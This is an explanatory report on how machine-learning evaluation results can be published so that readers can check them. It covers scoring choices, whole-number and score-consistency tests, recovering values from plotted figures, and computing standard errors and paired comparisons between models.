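# Reporting machine-learning evaluation results so that they can be checked: figures, tables, error bars and methods

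## What it takes to check an evaluation result

In machine learning, an evaluation is a test of an AI system under stated conditions that produces a score. For language models, the test is usually a fixed list of questions or tasks, called items, and the score is the share of items the model gets right. A widely used list is called a benchmark. Developers announce scores in blog posts, papers and model reports, which describe a new model and its tests. Companies use the scores to choose products, and governments use them to judge whether a model has dangerous abilities.

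Almost no one who reads a score helped produce it, so readers have to judge it from what the evaluator published, which may be a sentence, a table, a chart or a data file. Charts are harder to check because a bar or a dot can represent a number that the evaluator never printed. Whether a plot alone is enough to check a claim, and what else the evaluator must publish if it isn't, depends on what the evaluator did before drawing the plot.

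### From answers to a score

Suppose a paper reports that "model A scores 75.8% on 198 questions". The number 198 comes from GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Why benchmarking is hard*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, uses GPQA-Diamond to explain the many choices behind a score.

The evaluator picks a model version and somewhere to run it. Several companies may serve the same downloadable model, and Epoch AI found that GPQA-Diamond scores varied with the provider for every open model it tried, partly because some providers returned empty or cut-off answers. The evaluator then chooses the prompt, which is the text used to put the question to the model, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Four public software packages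 for GPQA-Diamond word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures are 0.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. If the model may use tools, the evaluator also chooses a scaffold, the software that lets a model act in steps. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

A grader marks each of the model's responses. The grader may be a person, a second language model, or a few lines of code that look for a letter from A to D. Suppose a model gets 150 items right and 40 wrong, and the provider returns an error on the other 8. If the evaluator counts the errors as wrong answers, the score is 150 out of 198, or 75.8%. If the evaluator excludes them, the score is 150 out of 190, or 78.9%. Either rule is defensible, but a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which one the evaluator used.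 Real evaluations can also have missing results. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble.

A reader also needs to know how many times the model was run through the evaluation and how the scores were combined. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reports that answers change from run to run even at temperature zero. One cause is the way providers process requests in batches. According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs on benchmarks like GPQA-Diamond. Unless the report states how the runs were combined, a reader can't tell an average over 16 runs from the best of 16.

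Some of these choices matter less than one might expect. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant with only 198 questions.

### Standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval

Three terms describe how much chance could have affected a score. The standard deviation measures how widely individual values spread around their mean. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one new sample to another, and it shrinks as the sample size grows. A confidence interval is a range built by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, often 95%.

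The score of 75.8% is a point estimate, a single number without a range. If model A answered each question once, and the 198 questions are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error is about 3 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 82%. Another model that scored 73% might well be just as good.

The phrase "a new sample" is ambiguous, though. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on the exact questions in the benchmark from accuracy on the broader universe of questions like them. The interval for the broader accuracy is wider because it also accounts for chance in which questions were included, and an unlabeled error bar could show either interval. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly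 in accuracy on the benchmark's own questions but not on the broader universe.

### Four checks

**Testing the arithmetic** is the easiest check because it needs only the printed numbers. A single-run score on 198 items must be a whole number of correct answers divided by 198. The possible values near model A's score are 75.3%, 75.8% and 76.3%, so a reported score of 75.5% would be a mistake. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) applied this reasoning to psychology. Of 260 articles, 71 reported means that the method could test, and 36 of those contained at least one mean that was impossible for the stated sample size. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine sets, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each of the nine.

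A reader who finds an impossible value knows that something went wrong, but not what the right value is. The test also works on one-decimal percentages only for samples of up to about 1,000, and AI evaluations can exceed that. If model A's score is an average over eight runs, it rests on 1,584 graded answers, and every one-decimal percentage is possible. So a reader needs to know the number of runs even for this simple check.

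Arithmetic can check more when the reported scores constrain each other. Kovács and Fazekas (2023), in *mlscorecheck*, present software that checks whether any set of right and wrong answers could have produced all the reported scores together. It uses the printed values, their rounding and the make-up of the test set. In their example, the test set has 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. An accuracy of 0.8464 is compatible with a sensitivity (the share of positive cases the system found) of 0.81 and an F1 score, a combined measure, of 0.4894, but no set of answers could produce those two scores with an accuracy of 0.8474. With an earlier form of the method, they found a systematic flaw affecting more than 100 papers on blood vessels in retinal images.

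**Re-analysis** means new calculations on the data behind a published result, without repeating the experiment. A sceptical reader might recompute model A's score without the eight errors, or make a paired comparison of two models on the same items. Both need item-level results, which are the score, and ideally the response, for every item and run. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run already generates such data and that evaluators routinely discard them after computing the aggregate score.

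**Comparison and pooling** use a result alongside other people's results. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond scores for eight models with scores reported elsewhere, seven by the models' developers and one by a third party. For GPT-5, the reported score was 85.7% and Epoch AI's was 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. That is mildly reassuring, but with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the test would have missed an exaggeration of three or four points. The comparison required a numerical score for each model.

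Published scores can also conflict. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites LLaMA 65B, an open model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The evaluators had used different harnesses, the programs that feed items to a model and mark the answers. Readers could see the conflict from the scores alone, but they needed to know the methods to explain it. Results are also harder to combine when evaluators publish only averages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks using average scores, because item-level data were not public for many of them. The paper acknowledges that, as a side effect, arbitrarily splitting a benchmark in two would double its weight.

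**Replication** means repeating the experiment to see whether the finding holds. It takes the most work of any check and requires the most detail in the methods section. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and compared the results with the official records item by item. They could not compare one benchmark because the same recipe had selected different examples. On another, the official record for the Pythia models held empty answers, all scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers that earned low but non-zero scores. With only the two averages, they would have seen a gap but could not have traced its cause. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports a similar comparison with HELM, in which agreement on individual items was high for several benchmarks, including the mathematics test GSM8K, and much poorer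 for others.

### What each form of publication permits

What it takes to check a result depends mostly on the form in which it is reported. Replication is a partial exception, because whether a second team can run the test depends on the description, the code and access to the model. The form still determines what value that team has to match.

| Form | Testing the arithmetic | Re-analysis | Comparison and pooling | Replication: the target |
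|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Yes, given items, runs and rounding | No, beyond a rough standard error | Yes, one score at a time | Exact to the rounding |
| Table | Yes, including totals and averages | Only of the summary scores | Yes | Exact to the rounding |
| Chart with printed values | As for a table | As for a table; error bars may exist only as drawings | Yes | Exact to the rounding |
| Chart without printed values | Gross errors only | Rough, after digitisation | Rough, after digitisation | Approximate |
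| Data file of scores | Yes, at full precision | Only of the summary scores | Yes, with little labour | Exact |
| Item-level results | Yes, by recounting | Yes | Yes, with paired comparison | Exact, item by item |

A figure-only result is one whose values appear in no text, table or file. Readers can recover those values only by digitisation, which means measuring them from the published plot. Whether the measurements are precise enough depends on the claim being checked as well as on the plot. Model A's possible scores are half a percentage point apart, so a reader who can measure its bar only to the nearest whole point cannot tell 150 correct answers from 151, and the arithmetic test is useless. The same reader can still see that model A beat a rival that scored 40%.

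The table does not rank models by usefulness. A plot with one dot per run can show that a model's scores fall into two clumps, which a table of means would hide.

### What "reproducible" means

People use the word for several different things. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers on the subject and sorted them into eight topics. They took three of these from the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists:

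- repeatability: the original authors can get the result again with their own code and data (12.9% of the papers);
- reproducibility: a different team can get it with the original code and data (16.8%);
- replicability: a different team, with different code or data or both, can get the same result or a congruent one (15.8%).

The largest group, 19.8%, dealt with how to decide which of several models is best. Only about one paper in six was mainly about reproducibility in the society's sense.

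Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* that a study can share enough to be reproducible in principle and still fail when somebody tries to reproduce it. They also distinguish the outcome of an experiment from its interpretation. If a second team gets 68.2% for model A instead of the published score but still finds it ahead of model B, the team has reproduced the interpretation but not the outcome.

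From here on, this report calls a result reproducible if a different team can obtain it from the original code and data. This narrow sense is the practical one for evaluations. "Replication" covers any repeat of the experiment, whether with the original code or new code. A rerun of a language model evaluation can match the original only approximately, because the model generates new answers each time. A successful rerun is also limited evidence that the result is correct, since, as Semmelrock and colleagues observe, the same code and data tend to give the same result even if one of them contains an error.

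### A good report of a bad test

None of the four checks guarantees that a test measures what its name suggests. This property, called construct validity, depends on the evaluation itself, not on how clearly it is reported. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) state explicitly that a model report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, provided it gives outside reviewers the information to find that out.

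Sometimes readers need that information for each individual item. Task 15 of bAbI, an older benchmark, is supposed to test basic deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* grouped the items by which models got them right. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Apparently, the models differed partly in how readily they named a particular animal as the frightening one, regardless of the premises. A reader could not have noticed this from an accuracy score for the task, even if the score was correct and came with a proper confidence interval and a full account of the method.

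## How much numerical information a plot preserves

A chart without printed values still encodes numbers as positions on the page. The plot's size, axis labels and file type determine how many digits a reader can recover.

### From a value to a position and back

Plotting software turns a data value v into a position u on the page with a simple rule:

u = av + b

A linear axis places a value v at position u = av + b, where a is the distance on the page per unit of data and b is the position of zero. Suppose a vertical axis runs from 0 to 100% over 400 pixels, and the zero line sits 50 pixels above the bottom of the image. Then a is 4 pixels per percentage point and b is 50 pixels. The software places model A's score of 75.8% at 4 × 75.8 + 50 = 353.2 pixels. A reader who finds the dot at pixel 353 reverses the rule, v = (u − b)/a, and gets (353 − 50)/4 = 75.75%. On a logarithmic axis, where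 equal distances stand for equal ratios, the same rule applies to the logarithm of v.

The reader has to work out a and b from the axis, and this step is called calibration. Two unknowns require two known points, usually a pair of labelled ticks. Ma, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *LinePilot Digitizer*, which presents a program for recovering curves from images, put the whole calculation in one line. If ticks with the values q₁ and q₂ sit at positions p₁ and p₂, a mark at position p has the value

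q = q₁ + (p − p₁)(q₂ − q₁)/(p₂ − p₁)

A mistake in placing either tick affects every value the reader recovers. If the reader puts the 100% tick two pixels too high, model A's score comes out as 75.4% instead of 75.8%, and a rival's 73.0% comes out as 72.6%. Both readings are almost 0.4 points too low, but the gap between the models is still 2.8 points. A plot can therefore show the difference between two close scores more accurately than the scores themselves.

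A reader can't work out an axis's scale from one labelled tick unless the bars start at zero, in which case the baseline serves as a second point. If the axis has no labels but the bars start at zero, the reader can recover only ratios, for example that model A's bar is 4% taller than model B's. A value printed above one bar would then let the reader calculate the others. But without axis labels, the reader can't check that the bars start at zero.

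### Reading pixels

A raster figure is a grid of pixels, so a reader can't locate a mark much more precisely than to within one pixel. On the 400-pixel axis, one pixel is 0.25 percentage points, so a two-pixel error is 0.5 points. This error is the same size everywhere on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis it is proportional to the value. If each tenfold increase spans 200 pixels, a two-pixel error changes the value by a factor of 10^(2/200), or 1.023, which is about 2.3%.

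The range of the axis matters as much as the size of the image. If the same 400 pixels cover only 60 to 80%, a two-pixel error shrinks to 0.1 percentage points. Truncating the axis this way exaggerates the differences between bars, but it also lets readers recover the values five times as precisely.

Errors in reading values from a plot can be small. Uwer (2007), in *EasyNData*, calibrated a physics plot with two mouse clicks and read 5.480 where the original data had 5.506, an error of about half a percent. Uwer deliberately chose a steep curve, which is harder to read because a small horizontal error also changes the vertical reading. In Ma and colleagues' automatic version of the program, the width and resolution of the image affected accuracy more than the shape of the curves did.

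A plot loses information where marks overlap, because each pixel has one colour and the mark on top hides whatever lies underneath. If two of model A's runs scored 75.8%, a plot with one dot per run may show a single dot for both, and the reader will count one run too few. When two curves of the same colour cross, it can be impossible to tell which is which afterwards.

Colour scales preserve values less precisely than axes. Even if a reader can distinguish 256 shades, which is a generous assumption, each shade covers about 0.4 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%, and a range of nearly 4% on a logarithmic scale that spans four tenfold steps. JPEG compression blurs the colours further, particularly around small dots. A well-known figure behind the Chinchilla scaling law, a disputed result about how large a language model should be, has this problem because it shows each model's training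 compute as the colour of its dot.

Approximate readings from a plot can still overturn a claim if the reading error is small compared with the discrepancy. In 2021, a team presented a method for sizing nanoparticles and reported that it agreed with a reference material to within 1 nanometre. Madison, Pintar and colleagues (2023), in *Letter to the Editor Concerning "Simultaneous, Single-Particle Measurements of Size and Loading…"*, measured the bars of the team's histograms and calculated means and standard deviations that the original article had not printed. Their uncertainties covered both reading errors and sampling. In one of the five test conditions, the standard deviation was 15.9 ± 0.6 nanometres, while the reference value was 6.3. To check their readings, they also calculated one kind of average that should have matched the sizes in the article's own table, and it did, within the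 uncertainty. Anyone who digitises a plot can make a similar check by first reading off a value that the paper also prints.

### When the file stores coordinates

A vector figure stores the position of each dot or line as decimal numbers, while a raster image stores a grid of pixels. *ChartDetective* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) compares their precision using an axis from 0 to 1,000. If the axis is 100 pixels long in a raster image, each pixel covers 10 units, so a reader can't distinguish 0 from 9. The axis would have to be 100 million pixels long to match the five decimals that a PDF can hold.

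Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, worked out how accurately a reader can recover a value from such a file. Two errors add up. The first comes from storage. The software rounds each position to a fixed number of decimals, so if Δ is the smallest step the file can record, the stored position is off by at most Δ/2. Dividing by the scale a converts this into data units. The second error comes from calibration. If the reader's estimates of a and b are each off by at most a small fraction ε, the error in a shifts the value by up to ε|v|, and the error in b shifts it by up to ε|b/a|. Leaving out terms too small to matter, the bound is

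|recovered value − true value| ≤ Δ/(2|a|) + ε(|v| + |b/a|)

Suppose a PDF shows model A's dot on an axis three inches tall. The axis covers 216 of the file's units, so a is 2.16 units per percentage point. If the file keeps three decimals, the storage error is at most 0.001/(2 × 2.16), or about 0.0002 percentage points. Sun and Xiao estimate that ε is usually between one part in 1,000 and one part in 10,000, which gives a calibration error of 0.01 to 0.1 points. Calibration therefore contributes at least 40 times as much error as storage, even though this file keeps few decimals.

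Sun and Xiao trace most of the calibration error to rounded tick labels. A tick labelled 0.5 might actually be at 0.497, and the file stores the tick's precise position but not its exact value. More ticks reduce this error, as do axis limits stated by the author. Sun and Xiao may overestimate the error for benchmark charts, since plotting software normally puts ticks labelled 0, 20 and 40 at exactly those values.

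Possible scores for a single run on GPQA-Diamond are half a point apart, so a reader can recover the exact number of correct answers from a plot even with an error of 0.1 points. A vector chart of such scores is therefore nearly as good as a table. When scores are averaged over eight runs, the possible values are 0.06 points apart, and an error of 0.1 points would leave more than one possible total.

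The program and the export format determine the storage error. Sun and Xiao express precision in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of positions the file can store along the axis. The table gives their figures as steps on an axis from 0 to 100% and includes the 400-pixel image for comparison. Matplotlib is the most common plotting library for Python, PGFPlots draws figures inside LaTeX documents, and R is a language for statistics.

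| Program and format | Precision in bits | Smallest step, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib, PDF | about 42 | 0.00000000002 |
| Matplotlib, SVG | about 32 | 0.00000002 |
| PGFPlots, PDF | about 25 | 0.000003 |
| Matplotlib, EPS | about 19 | 0.0002 |
| R, cairo_pdf | about 18 | 0.0004 |
| R, pdf() | about 14.5 | 0.004 |
| Raster image, 400 pixels | 8.6 | 0.25 |

Sun and Xiao write that the EPS format reduces Matplotlib's data to three or four significant figures, but the error they measured, about one part in a million, suggests closer to six. The differences between vector formats hardly matter for benchmark scores, because even the coarsest one in the table is almost 60 times finer than the raster image, and calibration limits the reader's precision more than any of them does. They become important when a reader wants the exact number that the author's computer held in memory.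 Among these formats, only Matplotlib's PDF and SVG files routinely make that possible. Converting a file can also reduce precision. A common tool that turns PDF into SVG cuts Matplotlib's 42 bits to about 28.

Vector files also keep marks that other marks cover, because the instruction to draw a hidden dot remains in the file. Hamlin (2022), in *Vector graphics extraction and analysis of electrical resistance data in Nature*, tested this on a figure whose raw data were available. The recovered curve matched the data even where other curves almost completely hid it. Hamlin then extracted about 70,000 points from two figures in a 2020 paper that had announced a room-temperature superconductor, and whose authors had not released their raw resistance data. *Nature* had retracted the paper the month before, over its handling of a different set of measurements. In the recovered resistance data,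 smooth stretches alternated with jumps of a fixed size, a pattern that readers could not have seen on the printed page. It looked as if someone had added together two signals of different precision.

How often a reader gets a vector file depends on the field and on where the reader looks. Masson and colleagues counted 5,855 charts in the 2015 to 2021 proceedings of CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, and found that 38% were vector graphics. They cite an earlier count of up to 70% at leading computer science conferences. In biomedicine, *Viziometrics* (2016) collected millions of figures from PubMed Central, a public archive of articles, and 99% of the image files were JPEGs. Those files were separate from the articles' PDFs, which may hold better copies. *Scientific Domain Knowledge Improves Vision-Language Fundus Models* (2026) used the PDFs for this reason.

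Hamlin suggests trying to select the text on the axes with the mouse. If that works, the figure is probably a vector graphic, though some publishers put vector axes around a raster plot.

### What perfect recovery leaves out

Sun and Xiao also propose verifying the recovered values by redrawing them with the same software and checking that the new file contains the same instructions for markers, lines and ticks. With many points, a match by chance is practically impossible. But the comparison ignores text, so a reader who misread every tick label by a factor of ten could apparently still pass.

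Even a successful recovery gives only the values the authors plotted, which may differ from those they measured. *PlotGround* (2026), a benchmark for digitising software, found 8 published figures that disagreed with the data their authors had deposited.

Plots often omit the sample size too, and readers can't work it out even from an exact score. A score of 25/33 (75.7576%), for example, could come from a test with 33 items, 198, or any other multiple of 33. The standard error with 33 items is about two and a half times as large as with 198.

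The heights of two bars don't show pairing, that is, which items each model got right. If model A answered 150 items correctly and model B 145, the chart would be the same whether A got right every item that B did plus five more, or A alone got 53 items right and B alone got 48. In the second case, the lead of five could easily be luck.

A plot does not show whether any items were excluded, or which prompt, temperature and scaffold were used. Hamlin had 70,000 accurate values from the superconductor figures and still could not tell how they had been processed. Hamlin concluded that releasing the raw data might settle the question.

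### The whole-number test

Readers can check a printed score more precisely than a score read from most plots, because a single-run score must be a whole number of correct answers divided by n, the number of items. To test a printed score, a reader takes the range of values that would round to it, multiplies both ends by n, and looks for a whole number between the results.

A score reported as 75.8% on 198 items lies between 75.75% and 75.85%, or 149.99 to 150.18 correct answers, so the count must be 150. For 76.0%, the range is 150.38 to 150.58, which contains no whole number, so a single run can't produce that score. A plot reading of 75.8%, give or take 1 point, corresponds to 148.1 to 152.1 correct answers and fits four counts, from 149 to 152. A range that wide always contains a whole number, so it can't expose an impossible score. To have any chance of exposing one, the reader would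 need an error below about 0.25 points, or one pixel on the 400-pixel axis.

The test can also reveal excluded items. If the evaluator leaves out model A's 8 errors, the resulting 78.9% matches no whole number out of 198, so a reader who knows the benchmark's size can tell there is a problem. The reader can't determine the cause from the percentage alone, since 150 correct answers out of 190 and 153 out of 194 both round to 78.9%.

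Brown and Heathers's GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) works the same way on average ratings. If 28 people each give a whole-number rating, the average can be 3.46 or 3.50, but not 3.47. The test requires whole-number data and a known sample size (*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience*, 2026). An AI evaluation that gives partial credit can break the whole-number condition. An average of exactly 5.125 may appear as 5.12 or 5.13, depending on the software, so a fair tester accepts both.

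Averaging over runs quickly weakens the test. With one run of 198 items, about 80% of scores with one decimal place are impossible. That share falls to 60% with two runs, 21% with four and 1% with five. A score of 76.0% is impossible with one run but possible with two, as 301 correct answers out of 396.

An evaluator can easily restore the test by reporting two decimals, which makes 84% of all scores impossible with eight runs. Printing the score of each run is even better, because each must be a whole number out of 198.

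### Checking several scores together

Scores that each pass the whole-number test may still contradict each other. Suppose a medical test set has 40 positive and 70 negative cases, and a paper reports an accuracy of 0.927 and a sensitivity of 0.950. The accuracy implies 102 correct answers out of 110, and the sensitivity implies 38 correct positives out of 40. That leaves 64 correct negatives, so the specificity, the share of negative cases classified correctly, must be 64/70, or 0.914. If the paper reports 0.929, which is 65/70, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

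The software package mlscorecheck, by Kovács and Fazekas, automates this reasoning. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) explains the method for binary classifiers. The program goes through every possible number of true positives and, for each, searches for a number of true negatives that would give all the reported scores after rounding.

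Averaged scores are also harder to check. Researchers with little data often use five-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into five parts, test a system on each part after training it on the other four, and average the five scores. The program then has to check every combination of counts across the parts, and it can test only four common measures. Fazekas and Kovács note that the test is stronger when a paper also reports the lowest and highest of the five scores.

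Printed scores alone can be enough to reveal serious errors. One group of papers predicted premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus, using a dataset with 38 positive and 262 negative cases, and some reported nearly perfect scores. One team rebuilt the methods of 11 such papers and concluded that the researchers had probably added artificial copies of the rare positive cases before dividing the data, so that near-duplicates of the training cases ended up in the tests. Fazekas and Kovács later examined one of these papers using only its printed scores. They tried all 918 ways of dividing the real cases into five parts, and none could have produced the scores. When they assumed 244 positive cases, the number the paper gave after adding artificial ones, they soon found a division that worked. That division is odd, with one positive case in one part and 100 in another, and it shows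 only that the scores could have arisen this way, so it is weaker evidence than the failure of all 918 divisions of the real cases.

In the papers on retinal blood vessels, the problem was that authors counted different pixels, usually without saying so. A photograph of the retina is a disc inside a dark rectangle. About 30% of the pixels lie outside the disc, and any program can easily classify these as containing no blood vessels. Some authors included them, which raises the accuracy, and others did not. Across 100 papers, about 30% of the scores were consistent with neither method. Each of the others was consistent with exactly one, so Fazekas and Kovács could work out which one the authors had used and correct the rankings.

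They also looked at the ten most-cited papers in a survey of skin-lesion classification. Seven gave enough detail to test. Two of the seven had no inconsistencies, three had a few that could be typos, and two had scores that did not fit the described experiment. One of those two reported an accuracy higher than both the sensitivity and the specificity. A reader can spot this error without software, because accuracy is a weighted average of the other two and must lie between them. The other paper used an unusual weighted definition of its scores, and its numbers did fit under that definition. The test can therefore establish an inconsistency only under the tester's assumptions about the experiment.

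Passing these tests is weak evidence that a score is right. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on errors in articles written by AI agents, notes that such checks show whether reported numbers agree with each other, not whether they came from the run described. The checks also can't detect bad marking. *The Metanym Game* (2026) tested twelve models on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, and a recount from the raw records matched every published accuracy. But when the researchers marked the answers again with a second, independently written program, they found that 6 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses had been marked correct without stating a final answer. Those marks are worth 3 percentage points, and the score is a whole number out of 198 with or without them.

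## What error bars mean and what a reader can calculate from them

An evaluator can count every answer correctly and still publish a score that is a few points too high or too low by chance. An error bar, the thin line through a dot or across the top of a bar, should show how large this chance error could be. Its length depends on which sources of chance variation the evaluator included and on whether it shows a standard error, a confidence interval or something else.

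### Where the variation comes from

Chance affects almost every score in two ways. The evaluator could have picked other similar items, and the model could have answered the same items differently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the difference with two models whose answers never change and who get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Rerunning the test would give the same scores. But the number of correct answers varies with a standard deviation of about 5 from one set of 100 questions to another, so a lead of two is little evidence that the second model is better.

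Repeated runs on the same items show only how much a model's answers vary between runs. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents that work at a command line, because its confidence intervals cover only this variation. Such intervals are adequate for accuracy on those exact items, but too narrow for accuracy on the wider set of similar items, which NIST treats as a separate quantity.

Even the variation in answers is hard to estimate from the totals of a few runs. Wang simulated five runs on 100 items and estimated the run-to-run variance first from the five totals and then from the answers to each item. The estimates based on totals scattered about 22 times as widely. An evaluator who keeps only the five totals loses most of the runs' information about noise.

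The training seed matters when a score is meant to describe a training method rather than one finished model. The seed fixes the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve language models, trained a small model with three different seeds. Most standard deviations across seeds were between one and three points, but the largest was 6.9. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy differed more between three training runs that varied only in the seed than it did after any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested. The same three models barely differed in the language or length of their reasoning, so seed noise on one measure is a poor guide to seed noise on another.

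When a language model marks the answers, the grader is another source of variation. A judge model may give higher scores to one system's style, and this bias affects every item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that this part of the error shrinks only when more judges are added, however many items are marked.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* (Messing, 2026) distinguishes fixed, non-random settings, such as temperature and the scoring method, from items, prompt wordings and repetitions, whose effects shrink with averaging. Running a test a thousand times at one temperature doesn't show what would happen at another. Messing recommends reporting how much the score changes with such settings alongside the score.

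### Miller's formulas

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random sample from an imaginary, much larger pool. If s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n items and s̄ is their mean, the standard error of the mean is

SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

When each item is simply right or wrong, this is almost exactly

SE = √( s̄(1 − s̄)/n )

For a score of 70% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30/500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval from 66.0% to 74.0%. Even with a single run, this standard error includes variation from both the choice of items and the sampling of answers, because both contribute to the spread of the item scores. It does not include variation from the training seed or the grader.

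If the model answers each item K times, the evaluator should average the answers to each item first and then apply the formula to those averages. Miller splits the variance into two parts:

SE² = (V_items + V_answers/K)/n

V_items measures how much the items differ in difficulty for the model, and V_answers measures how much its answers to one item vary. More runs reduce only the part of the variance that comes from V_answers. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items, so V_items is 1/12 and V_answers is 1/6. Two runs then cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds.

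Evaluators sometimes treat all the answers as independent. Model A's eight runs on 198 items would then count as 1,584 items, with a standard error of 1.1 points. If items and answers contribute to the variance in the same proportions as in Miller's example, the correct standard error is about 2.0 points.

Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem, because it can widen the differences between items even as it makes answers more consistent. An item that the model got right 60% of the time may become one that it always gets right, and a 40% item may become one that it always gets wrong. In another of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero removes V_answers and triples V_items.

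**Related items** require a correction. Several questions may concern the same passage of text, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably miss all of them. Miller adds a term for this:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If a model tends to get related items right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In the extreme case, where the model gets either all or none of the items in each cluster right, a cluster provides only as much information as a single item.

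Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Simple SE | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

MGSM consists of 250 problems, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 items give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. A reader can't work this out from the score, but the number of clusters limits how large the standard error can be. If a model always got all ten versions of a problem right or all ten wrong, the standard error would reach its maximum of √10 times the simple one, or 2.7 points.

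Few developers have published intervals for question-and-answer benchmarks, though Miller names the report on Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, as an exception. That report used the formula for right-or-wrong answers throughout. Miller thinks its intervals are probably too narrow for reading tests, where items come in clusters, and too wide for tests with partial credit. Wang adds that readers learn nothing new from such intervals, since anyone can calculate them from the accuracy and the number of items.

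### Comparing two models

Most readers want to know whether one model is better than another. Suppose model C scores 70% and model D scores 74% on the same 500 items, with one run each. Their standard errors are 2.05 and 1.96 points. If the two sets of item scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

SE_difference = √(SE_C² + SE_D²) = √(2.05² + 1.96²) = 2.84 points

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z = 4/2.84 = 1.41. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96, so this one isn't.

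But models tend to find the same items hard. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two scores on each item and calculates the standard error of those differences. The result is the same as subtracting a term that depends on r, the correlation between the two models' item scores:

SE_paired = √(SE_C² + SE_D² − 2r × SE_C × SE_D)

With r = 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.01 points and z rises to 1.99. The same two scores now differ significantly, though only just. The correlation depends on how many items only one of the two models got right, which the totals don't show, as with models A and B earlier. For models C and D, the possibilities include these:

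| Only C right | Only D right | Correlation | SE of the difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 4.56 |
| 41 | 61 | 0.50 | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| 91 | 111 | 0.00 | 2.84 | 1.41 |
| 130 | 150 | −0.39 | 3.34 | 1.20 |

In every row, model C has 350 correct answers and model D has 370, but the evidence for a real difference ranges from negligible to overwhelming.

According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, correlations between frontier models on popular benchmarks are usually between 0.3 and 0.7. For models C and D, correlations in that range give a z between 1.69 and 2.57, which is narrower than before but still includes the threshold for significance. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and suggests a rule of thumb that the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model's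 score. This gives z = 4/2.05 = 1.95, just short of significance. The rule is useful for dismissing a lead of one point or accepting a lead of ten, but a case as close as this one can only be decided with item-level results.

An evaluator who can't release item-level results can instead publish the statistics that readers would have calculated from them. Miller proposes a table that lists, for each pair of models, the difference in their scores, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the two models' scores. A leaderboard of 20 models would need 190 rows. Wang recommends that the builders of benchmarks and leaderboards run all these comparisons themselves and publish the noise levels. If they release item-level results, third parties can run the comparisons too.

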